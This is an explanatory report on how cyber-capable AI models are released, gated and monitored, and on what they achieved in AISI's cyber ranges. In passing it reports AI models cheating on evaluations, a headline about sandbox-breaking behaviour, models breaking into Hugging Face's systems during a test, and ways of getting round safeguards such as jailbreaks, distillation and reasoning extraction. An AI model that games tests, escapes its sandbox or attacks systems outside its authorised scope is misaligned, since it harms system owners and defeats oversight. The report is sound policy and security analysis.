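# Wide access to cyber-capable AI models: release decisions, access controls and security consequences

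## What cyber-capable models are and how organisations hold them

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find flaws in software and build working attacks that exploit them, with little human help. Most are general models that also write reports and ordinary programs. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic gave access to one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and other large firms, along with roughly 40 further organisations (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By June about 200 organisations had access, and since October security teams have been able to apply for access to its successors.

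Giving many firms access to the same model that can break into software could help defenders a great deal. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks argued that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle", and that defenders catch up with attackers only when everyone can test their own code. But each new holder is another place from which access can leak, and all the holders depend on one supplier and are exposed to the same flaws that the model misses.

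### One flaw, from discovery to patch

For example, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find a bug in code about 27 years old in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug affected how OpenBSD handled TCP, a protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic and numbers every byte. A TCP extension called selective acknowledgement lets the receiving computer report which ranges of bytes have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. OpenBSD accepted some reports with invalid ranges, so anyone could crash an OpenBSD server by sending it a few such packets. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described searching the public record for the fix. He found a notice dated 25 March 2026 and a new check that skips any reported range beginning before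 the oldest byte still awaiting acknowledgement.

The missing check was a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. The malformed packets were an *exploit*, code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control or, as here, to crash a machine. Until Anthropic told OpenBSD's maintainers about it, the flaw was a *zero-day*, one with no fix because the maintainers do not know of it. The new check that fixes the flaw is a *patch*.

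A patch protects only the servers whose owners install it, and publishing it shows everyone where the flaw was. Willison, who had no part in the discovery, found the changed code on the day Anthropic announced the model. An attacker could do the same and then search for machines that still run the old version.

Exploits that take control of a machine usually require more work than ones that only crash a server. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher whom Willison quotes, described the model combining three, four or sometimes five vulnerabilities, each of little use alone, into one attack. A model can be good at finding flaws without being very good at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, found vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, by Anthropic's count.

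Firms also pay people to attack them. In a *penetration test*, specialists try to break into a system with its owner's consent and report how they did it. A *red team* imitates a real adversary, often over weeks and without warning the staff, so the exercise also tests whether anyone notices the attack. Both work within an *authorised scope*, which is the set of systems and actions the owner has permitted, and running the same commands on a machine outside that scope is an intrusion.

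### Why a list of forbidden topics fails

An administrator who has patched an OpenBSD server can test the patch directly by sending the packets that crashed the old version and checking whether the server stays up. A saboteur needs exactly the same packets, so the two could send a model identical requests. The difference lies in who owns the target and whether the owner agreed, and a prompt is not reliable evidence of either, since an attacker can claim to be the administrator.

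When Anthropic launched two models on 9 June, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the same queries that help security professionals could be dangerous in the hands of malicious actors. Banning the whole subject would take the tool away from defenders, but without any restrictions attackers could use it too.

Developers therefore draw lines that only approximate the distinction they care about. In September Anthropic began to let ordinary customers use Claude Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but it still diverted penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Treating source code differently from compiled programs makes some sense, because a company normally has the source of its own software and an outsider often has only the compiled version. But OpenBSD's source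 is public, so an outsider can search it as easily as a maintainer can, and finding a vulnerability is part of an attacker's work even if the search goes no further.

This difficulty affects even the rules for vetted professionals. Anthropic forbids denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable to its users, at every level of its scheme for security teams. The OpenBSD packets could be used in such an attack. The rule makes sense as a ban on attacking somebody else's server, but it cannot work as a ban on discussing or reproducing the technique. Someone therefore has to find out who the user is and what work they do, which is a separate kind of control from judging the wording of a request.

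### The model, its safeguards and the customer's permission

People discussing "access to Mythos" often conflate the model, its safeguards and a customer's permission to use it. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and determine what the system can do. Safeguards limit what a user can obtain from the model. They include refusals that the developer trains into it, classifiers (separate automated checks that label requests or answers and can block them) and monitoring. Permission is the developer's decision about which model a customer may use and which safeguards to relax for them.

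Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is open to all customers and has classifiers that pass risky cyber requests to a weaker model. Anthropic offers Mythos to vetted organisations with some of those safeguards relaxed.

Safeguards can lower a model's scores on ordinary tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on programming tasks they carry out by themselves, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Fable 5.1, although the two have identical weights. Fable probably scored lower because classifiers stepped in on some of its tasks and an older model finished them. Fable's published scores therefore reflect both the model and its safeguards, and understate what the weights could do without them.

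Permission varies separately from access to a model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a trusted-access programme that relaxes cyber safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose Anthropic has checked. It covers the Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, so one approval changes the safeguards on several models. It doesn't change the biology safeguards. Anthropic's parallel programme for life scientists relaxes those and leaves the cyber safeguards unchanged. As a result, two customers with access to Mythos can have quite different requests refused.

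Approval does not cover a whole company by default. Anthropic ties it to one customer account, and the company must apply separately for any other account. For customers who connect their own software to the models, approval takes effect only in the workspaces to which an administrator assigns it, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. One engineer at an approved firm may therefore have no more access than a member of the public, while a colleague can use the models to write exploits. On the smaller Team plans, approval applies to every user, and the firm cannot limit it to some of them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any approval if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

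The distinction matters because each part can fail on its own. A jailbreak makes a model give help that its safeguards should block, without changing the user's permission. Someone who steals a password gets the victim's permission, including any relaxed safeguards. On 12 June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and all customers at once lost permission to use them, although the models themselves had not changed.

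### Four ways of holding a model

An organisation can "have" a model in many ways, from typing questions into a web page to storing the weights on its own machines. The type of access determines who can monitor the model's use, who can intervene and who could copy it.

| Route | Who can see the use | Who can stop it | Who could copy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own interface | The developer, within the limits of any privacy exemption | The developer; the customer's administrators for their own staff | Customers never receive the weights but can train an imitation on the answers |
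| Cloud provider | The cloud provider, the developer or both, depending on the service and settings | Either company | Customers can train an imitation; the cloud provider also houses the weights |
| Security product | The product's maker and usually the developer | Either company | The product's customers see too little to imitate much; its maker sees more |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone who obtains the file |

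Customers who use a model through the developer's interface send text or files to the developer's servers and receive answers. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic to Mythos-class models (its name for the tier above Opus, which includes Fable) for 30 days, because some attacks are spread over many requests and checking each request alone can miss the pattern. It said it would log every time staff read the data and would not train on it.

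Some business customers have exemptions and leave no such record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company has designed a system for them called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but had not made it available by late November. The system keeps the records in cloud storage that the customer controls and runs automated monitoring on them there. By default, the customer does any human review. This addresses a real concern about confidential code, but if someone inside a firm misuses the model, the first person to read the evidence may work for the same firm.

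The developer keeps the weights, but a model's answers can reveal some of what the weights contain. In *distillation*, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. Anthropic says that distillers often work on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that the resulting models may reach the public without adequate safeguards. In one known technique, users could extract a model's reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation while preserving the record of that reasoning. Anthropic blocked this technique with Fable 5.1, at first only for new accounts.

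Many firms rent models through their cloud provider, and until June 2026 this could keep the developer from seeing how customers used its model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, is a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from several developers. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that data from all Claude models before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed within AWS. To use those two models, customers had to choose a setting that lets AWS share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic, and AWS blocked requests made under any other setting.

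Monitoring on Bedrock still has a gap. InfoQ described human review of the shared data, but Anthropic's later guidance states that Bedrock does not support human review of automated safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program requires by default. For now, Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who already have an exemption from data retention, so relaxed cyber safeguards are, oddly, available only to customers with that exemption.

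Google Cloud takes a more active part by running automated checks on logged prompts to every version of Mythos and Fable. It lets authorised employees assess the prompts that these checks flag, and it may suspend a customer who ignores its questions or repeats the abuse. It also applies Anthropic's terms to these customers, so either company can cut them off.

With a security product, the customer never prompts the model. In Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for checking code, a user picks a code repository, Mythos scans it, and the user receives a list of findings, each with a type, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix. A person must approve every patch. Firms with a Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 this way without joining the Cyber Verification Program (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*,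 2026). They therefore get the model's results without permission to use the model directly.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues for this route on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model. Someone who can receive only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. This seems right, but Anthropic offers no measurement of the remaining risk. The argument is also stronger for some outputs than for others. An alert about an intruder helps an attacker very little, but a precise description of an unfixed flaw is useful to anyone who wants to exploit it. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, and much of the risk depends on whether customers scan only their own code.

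Other companies can also build on Mythos, but Anthropic must approve each offering separately. In a *managed service*, a security firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. In a *constrained product*, clients use a tool but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was accepting applications only for managed services. It now also accepts applications for constrained products that do defensive work, provided it can retain the data. It does not yet accept any product that lets clients prompt the model. If Anthropic withdrew its approval from a security firm, all of that firm's clients would lose the service, regardless of their own conduct.

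**Downloaded weights.** Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run it privately. The developer cannot see how the model is used or recall the weights, and can set conditions on use only through a licence. Trained refusals come with the download, but anyone who holds the weights can train them away, and nobody has to run the developer's separate classifiers. AWS keeps traffic that its classifiers flag on OpenAI's other models for up to 30 days, but it exempts gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Monitoring such a model on one host would achieve little, because a user can run the same weights elsewhere.

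Anthropic offers Mythos and Fable, which share the same weights, only through hosted services and products. If those weights leaked, anyone with a copy could use the model without the classifiers and without needing approval.

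## What the models can do when their safeguards are off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models, often before release. It has published the most detailed evidence from outside the developers of what someone could do with a cyber-capable model whose safeguards are off. In its hardest test, OpenAI's models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI puts on the public versions. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it with roughly as few restrictions. An approved organisation, or a thief using its login, would face somewhat more restrictions, because developers relax only some safeguards for approved customers.

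### The Last Ones

AISI's simplest practical tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a target and retrieves a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each challenge tests only a few skills in isolation, while a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. A model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole intrusion.

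AISI tests whole attacks on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built by experts. In its early ranges, the model started with access to the network and had to exploit a series of vulnerabilities, each of which opened the way to the next.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database. The model has to map the network, exploit flaws, steal logins, move from machine to machine and take apart some of the software to work out what it does. It acts through a simple program that runs its commands and returns the results, and it can use the tools in Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. It estimated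 that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the range.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

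Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, chance alone would put the newer one this far ahead, or further, nearly one time in five. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, which is modelled on industrial systems and which no model had solved before, so the improvement is probably real. Both versions had the same name, so knowing which model a customer can use is not enough to tell how capable it is.

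The Last Ones had no defenders or defensive software, and a model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them.

### How quickly the capability has grown

AISI measures the trend with a separate set of shorter tasks. It rates each task by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

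In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

AISI's tasks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview's full abilities. Only six take a person eight hours or more, and the model solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI sets that limit deliberately low so that it can compare models. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

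The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, and figures from METR, a non-profit that runs similar tests on software engineering, imply 4.2 months. The evidence that growth is rapid is much stronger than the evidence for any exact rate. In July, AISI also reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts rather than the skill a task was meant to test.

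### Zero Energy

By the summer, The Last Ones also had little room left to measure improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model, and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed it in AISI tests, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and published the first results on 1 December 2026. It worked with the US security company SpecterOps and did not deliberately build in a route to the goal. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the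 range.

The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate parts for corporate work, management and research. Each is its own *forest* in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, so breaking into one does not automatically give control of another. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further protections, including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that watches each machine for attacks.

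Each model started on a Kali Linux machine that could reach the network but had no login for any of the company's accounts. Its task was to recover the password hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an intruder can often log in with the hash itself. This hash would give the model control of the research domain's Windows systems. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

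| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved none | – | – |

Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

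How the two models worked may matter more than how long they took. They had no planted route to find, so they formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built or repaired their own tools. They used knowledge of cryptography and of the inner workings of protocols and operating systems. According to Zorz, AISI had seen nothing like this in its earlier ranges. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly completed The Last Ones, so being able to follow a planted chain was evidently not enough here.

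AISI misconfigured a router, which made the test easier than it had intended. The models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage accounts, without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. AISI, as quoted by Mathur, described this as a position of "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder were already inside. The models still had no login, and no route from that position was known, so their success remains impressive. But the results don't show that they could have got in from outside.

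AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly in its simulation, where virtual machines run inside other virtual machines. One of these, Credential Guard, protects stored logins from an intruder who has taken over a machine. Since the whole attack was a search for a login, the lack of this protection may well have made it easier, though there is no way to measure how much from these runs.

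The test had other limits. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to what it detected. The systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users, no old equipment and no cloud services, which most companies rely on to manage their logins.

The models' task was made harder because they had no internet access and nobody helped them when they got stuck. Zorz notes AISI's view that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' skill, but it doesn't account for the missing defenders or the router, which made the test easier.

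### The developers' own tests

The December results covered only OpenAI's models, and AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy. The main published figures for the latest version of Mythos are therefore Anthropic's own.

OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different benchmarks. OpenAI uses ExploitGym, which Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* describes as a test of how well a model can carry out attacks and exploit vulnerabilities in controlled scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, scored 48.5%, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%.

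Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a benchmark that tests whether a model can rediscover flaws listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5, a less restricted model, scored 81.3%.

These percentages cannot show whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model is stronger, because ExploitGym tests carrying out attacks while CVE Rediscovery tests finding flaws. Scores also depend on how difficult the tasks are. A test built from published flaws can overstate a model's ability, since the model may have seen the flaw or its fix during training.

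Even the gap between Anthropic's two models, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may be smaller than the CVE Rediscovery figures suggest. According to a footnote to those figures, the two performed about equally on other tests. If those tests are the better guide, an organisation approved for Mythos gains less from the stronger model than from the relaxed safeguards, which approved customers can also get on Opus.

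In FrontierCyber, an outside test run by the security company Irregular, models attack real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on Easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on Medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on Hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. In a separate test of whole attacks, which required models to plan and to recover from setbacks, average success rose from 27% to 59%.

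The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that all nine models tested by the consulting firm Booz Allen scored near the maximum at finding a planted flaw, but zero at finding a genuine flaw they had not seen before in a large software library. This suggests that high scores on planted flaws are weak evidence of how well models can search large, real programs. A single flaw cannot show that models are generally unable to find new ones, and Mythos Preview's discovery of the old OpenBSD bug is one counterexample.

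### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses evidence of this kind to assign formal levels to how dangerous a model's abilities are. A model reaches *High* in cyber security if it removes existing bottlenecks to running attacks at scale, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in real operations.

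*GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) paraphrases the criteria for *Critical*, the top level. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without a person guiding each step, or plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when given only a goal. A hardened system is one whose owner has deliberately made it difficult to attack.

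OpenAI rated none of its models up to and including GPT-5.6 Sol above High. In a launch statement quoted in thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, it called the GPT-5.6 models a meaningful step up in cyber security that fell short of Critical. On 7 August it said it could no longer rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra, and by early September it had assigned that level. It also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, according to Diario TI.

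OpenAI's evidence for Astra mostly concerns the first way of reaching Critical. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* reported that Astra found two zero-days during one evaluation and combined them in a working attack. When expert testers used it against a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that began when the browser opened a web file, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

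Zero Energy fits the second way quite closely, since AISI gave the models only a goal. Both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, which matches how OpenAI's levels divide them. This is useful outside support for OpenAI's judgement, although a network without a security team is only partly "protected". Irregular's Elite challenges show that a Critical model can still fail at many tasks. Anthropic does not use OpenAI's levels, so those levels cannot rank Mythos against Astra.

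### Why solving a range does not give the odds against a real company

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy, so the result doesn't show what share of companies it could break into. If Zero Energy has a weakness the model can reliably find, the model will succeed there every time, yet it might fail every time on a network without such a weakness. More runs on Zero Energy would give a better estimate of the model's reliability there, but estimating how many networks it can break into would require tests on many different ones.

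A real attack also has stages that the range left out. Roughly, the chance of a breach is the product of three probabilities:

P(breach) = P(the attacker can use the model) × P(it gets inside the network) × P(it reaches its goal before the defenders stop it)

AISI guaranteed full use of the model by switching off its safeguards, and the router mistake nearly guaranteed a way inside. Zero Energy then tested only part of the model's ability to find a route, because nobody was trying to stop it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker with full use of the model had a 30% chance of getting inside a company and a 40% chance of finishing before anyone responded. Even if the model could always find a route, the attack would succeed only 12% of the time.

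Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Real companies have old software, forgotten servers and staff whom an attacker can trick, so the Zero Energy results could understate the danger to a poorly run company.

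An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach has even better odds. If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, 100 attempts on different companies would produce at least one breach about 87% of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, the 100 attempts would cost about $17,000. So the risk across an economy can be serious even if an attack on any one company is unlikely to succeed.

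In one real case in July, OpenAI's models, running with reduced refusals during a test on ExploitGym, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. Diario TI reported that Haigh thinks the newest models can probably breach some British organisations on their own. He expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, a company would have most of a day to respond, but one that leaves its alerts unread from Friday evening to Monday morning could miss the whole attack.

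## Staged release: who was admitted, in what order and why

A company can use a cyber-capable model to find vulnerabilities in its own systems before attackers do. This helps only if the company gets the model and fixes the vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally good tool. To give defenders that time, developers use staged release, giving a model to successively larger groups and deciding at each step whether to continue. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 for a different reason. It published larger and larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, over nine months because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading articles.

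### What a head start is worth

Since a patch protects only the machines that run it, a head start protects a machine only if:

time to find the flaw + time to write the patch + time to install it < time until attackers have an equal tool

Nobody knows when other developers will match Mythos. In early June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many would do so within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and could then release their models without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, organisations that had Mythos Preview from early April had 8 to 14 months to prepare. Those that joined in June had 6 to 12 months, and a security team that gained access in early October had 2 to 8.

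Suppose a maker of industrial controllers needs a month to find a flaw and another to fix it, and its customers then take nine months to install the fix because they can stop their machines only for planned maintenance. If the work starts in early April 2026, it ends in March 2027, which is soon enough only if attackers take most of the forecast period to catch up. If it starts in October, it ends in September 2027, which is too late even on the slowest forecast. A web company that updates its own servers overnight would probably finish in time in both cases.

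By this reasoning, the organisations that patch most slowly should get access first. But many of these are hospitals and utilities with small security teams, which are also the least able to use a powerful model well or keep their login credentials secure.

One rival moved faster than the forecast had predicted for many companies. Less than three months after the first partners received Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning browser flaws into full exploits. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and it put safeguards on the model, so attackers did not get an equal tool. Still, the result shows that a developer has little control over how long the head start it offers will last.

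Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage. A head start alone cannot provide one because it runs out, but some partners now run Mythos Preview on new code before releasing it, which is a better reason for that hope. Software makers see their code before attackers do, unless they develop it in public, and they can keep checking it this way after everyone has the model. Old code already running in power stations and hospitals does not benefit from these checks.

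### Three degrees of access

In 2025 researchers proposed a framework with three options for how widely to release models with strong cyber skills. Under their approach, which they called *differential access*, a developer shapes access so that defenders gain more than attackers do.

Under *Promote Access*, the developer opens the model to everyone, or encourages particular defenders to adopt it by offering early access or money. This suits models with modest abilities, or abilities that anyone can already get from a downloadable model. Under *Manage Access*, the developer checks who its customers are and gives different groups access to different abilities. Under *Deny by Default*, it admits only a few chosen defenders. The researchers reserved this for extreme cases, such as a model that could give a poorly funded criminal the abilities of a state. Even then they wanted some defenders to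 have access, although in the most restrictive version only the developer and governments would use the model.

Who gets access depends first on what the model can do. Under one proposal, developers would rate a model on a scale from AISI that runs from 0, no skill, to 6, the skill of a well-resourced state, and go by its highest score in any area. A model that scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another would count as a 5. Safeguards can lower the effective level, so a developer can sell a restricted version widely and keep a less restricted one for a few users.

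Under the framework, access also depends on how securely and competently an organisation could use the model, and on how much damage an attack on that organisation would do to others. Makers of operating systems and security products rate highly on both counts. In the framework's example of a tiered scheme, they are in the first tier and get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers are in the second tier. They could have the model write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, but not plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary model.

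A water utility is hard to place in a staged release because many people depend on it, but it may employ nobody who can run the model safely. The model's operator could carry out mock attacks on the utility's behalf and report the results, so that the utility wouldn't need access itself.

Delaying access also carries a risk, because a hostile state may build or steal a comparable model while ordinary defenders wait, leaving them to face it unprepared. The researchers called this an *offensive overhang*. They gave no fixed rule for weighing it against the risk of misuse, so two developers could follow the framework and still release equally capable models quite differently.

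Anthropic's first release of Mythos Preview looks like Deny by Default, and its Cyber Verification Program looks like Manage Access. Anthropic also sells the same weights to the public, behind classifiers, under the name Fable. A developer can therefore apply different options to one model at the same time, so a model can't always be described simply as released or unreleased.

### Project Glasswing

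Anthropic provided access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 50 partners had access in early April and used the model to scan their own code, where they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first two months. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It wanted to reach industries it had barely covered in April, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It also took on many vendors, meaning companies and non-profits that maintain code that many other organisations rely on. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

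Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours organisations that many people depend on, whether large or small. A hospital that serves one city would not qualify, but a small firm that writes software for thousands of hospitals might, and one repair to its software protects every hospital that installs the update. This seems a sensible way to choose if a developer can admit only 200 organisations.

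However, outsiders cannot easily check how well Anthropic applied the test. In the announcement, Anthropic did not name the new partners or explain how the estimate was made. The figure held for "most partners", so it was not a firm minimum. An organisation with equal reach that Anthropic passed over would have had little basis for challenging the decision.

Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than the 200 that Glasswing had reached. It said that wider release had to wait for safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to let defenders work, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet.

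Seven days later, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Fable's classifiers were not designed for that precision and, Anthropic later said, blocked dual-use cyber work, so the release was less contradictory than it looks.

Anthropic next widened access on 21 August, mostly by letting more organisations receive the model's results. Customers on Claude Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build the model into products that already protect hospitals, utilities and financial systems. It promised Mythos-class access to teams in the Cyber Verification Program, and that access followed in October. It also continued to work with the US government to add operators of critical infrastructure to Glasswing.

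The first Enterprise scans came about four and a half months after the first Glasswing access. Based on Anthropic's June forecast, that was between a third and a little over half of the head start.

### OpenAI's shorter stages

OpenAI first gave defenders a more permissive version of a model already in service. In August, it delayed GPT-6 Astra after warning that the model might be Critical. Three days after the warning, it announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work. It offered the model through Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders. Daybreak's Blue tier relaxes the safeguards on general models, and its Red tier adds models trained for security work.

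OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gave the familiar reason that trusted defenders should have such tools before attackers use AI at scale. Another reason was that existing safeguards were hindering the defenders OpenAI wanted to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on all the leading models.

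The Hacker News (2026) listed Accenture, Akamai, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, PwC and Sophos among the organisations that received GPT-5.6-Cyber. Most of them sell security products or advice. Like Anthropic's vendors, they can pass the benefit on to many customers, but they can also charge for it.

GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, in two steps that OpenAI planned days apart. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of Daybreak organisations would get it first. ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise customers and developers using OpenAI's API (the interface through which other programs call the model) would get it "in the coming days". According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the first step was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities.

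A few days is enough time to scan some code and perhaps write a few urgent patches, but rarely enough to get patches onto other people's machines, so the early access alone was of almost no use. However, the approved organisations and the public also received different capabilities. OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) likewise noted that the broadly released version did not make all of them equally accessible. The important head start is access to those withheld capabilities, which lasts as long as the safeguards on the public version hold.

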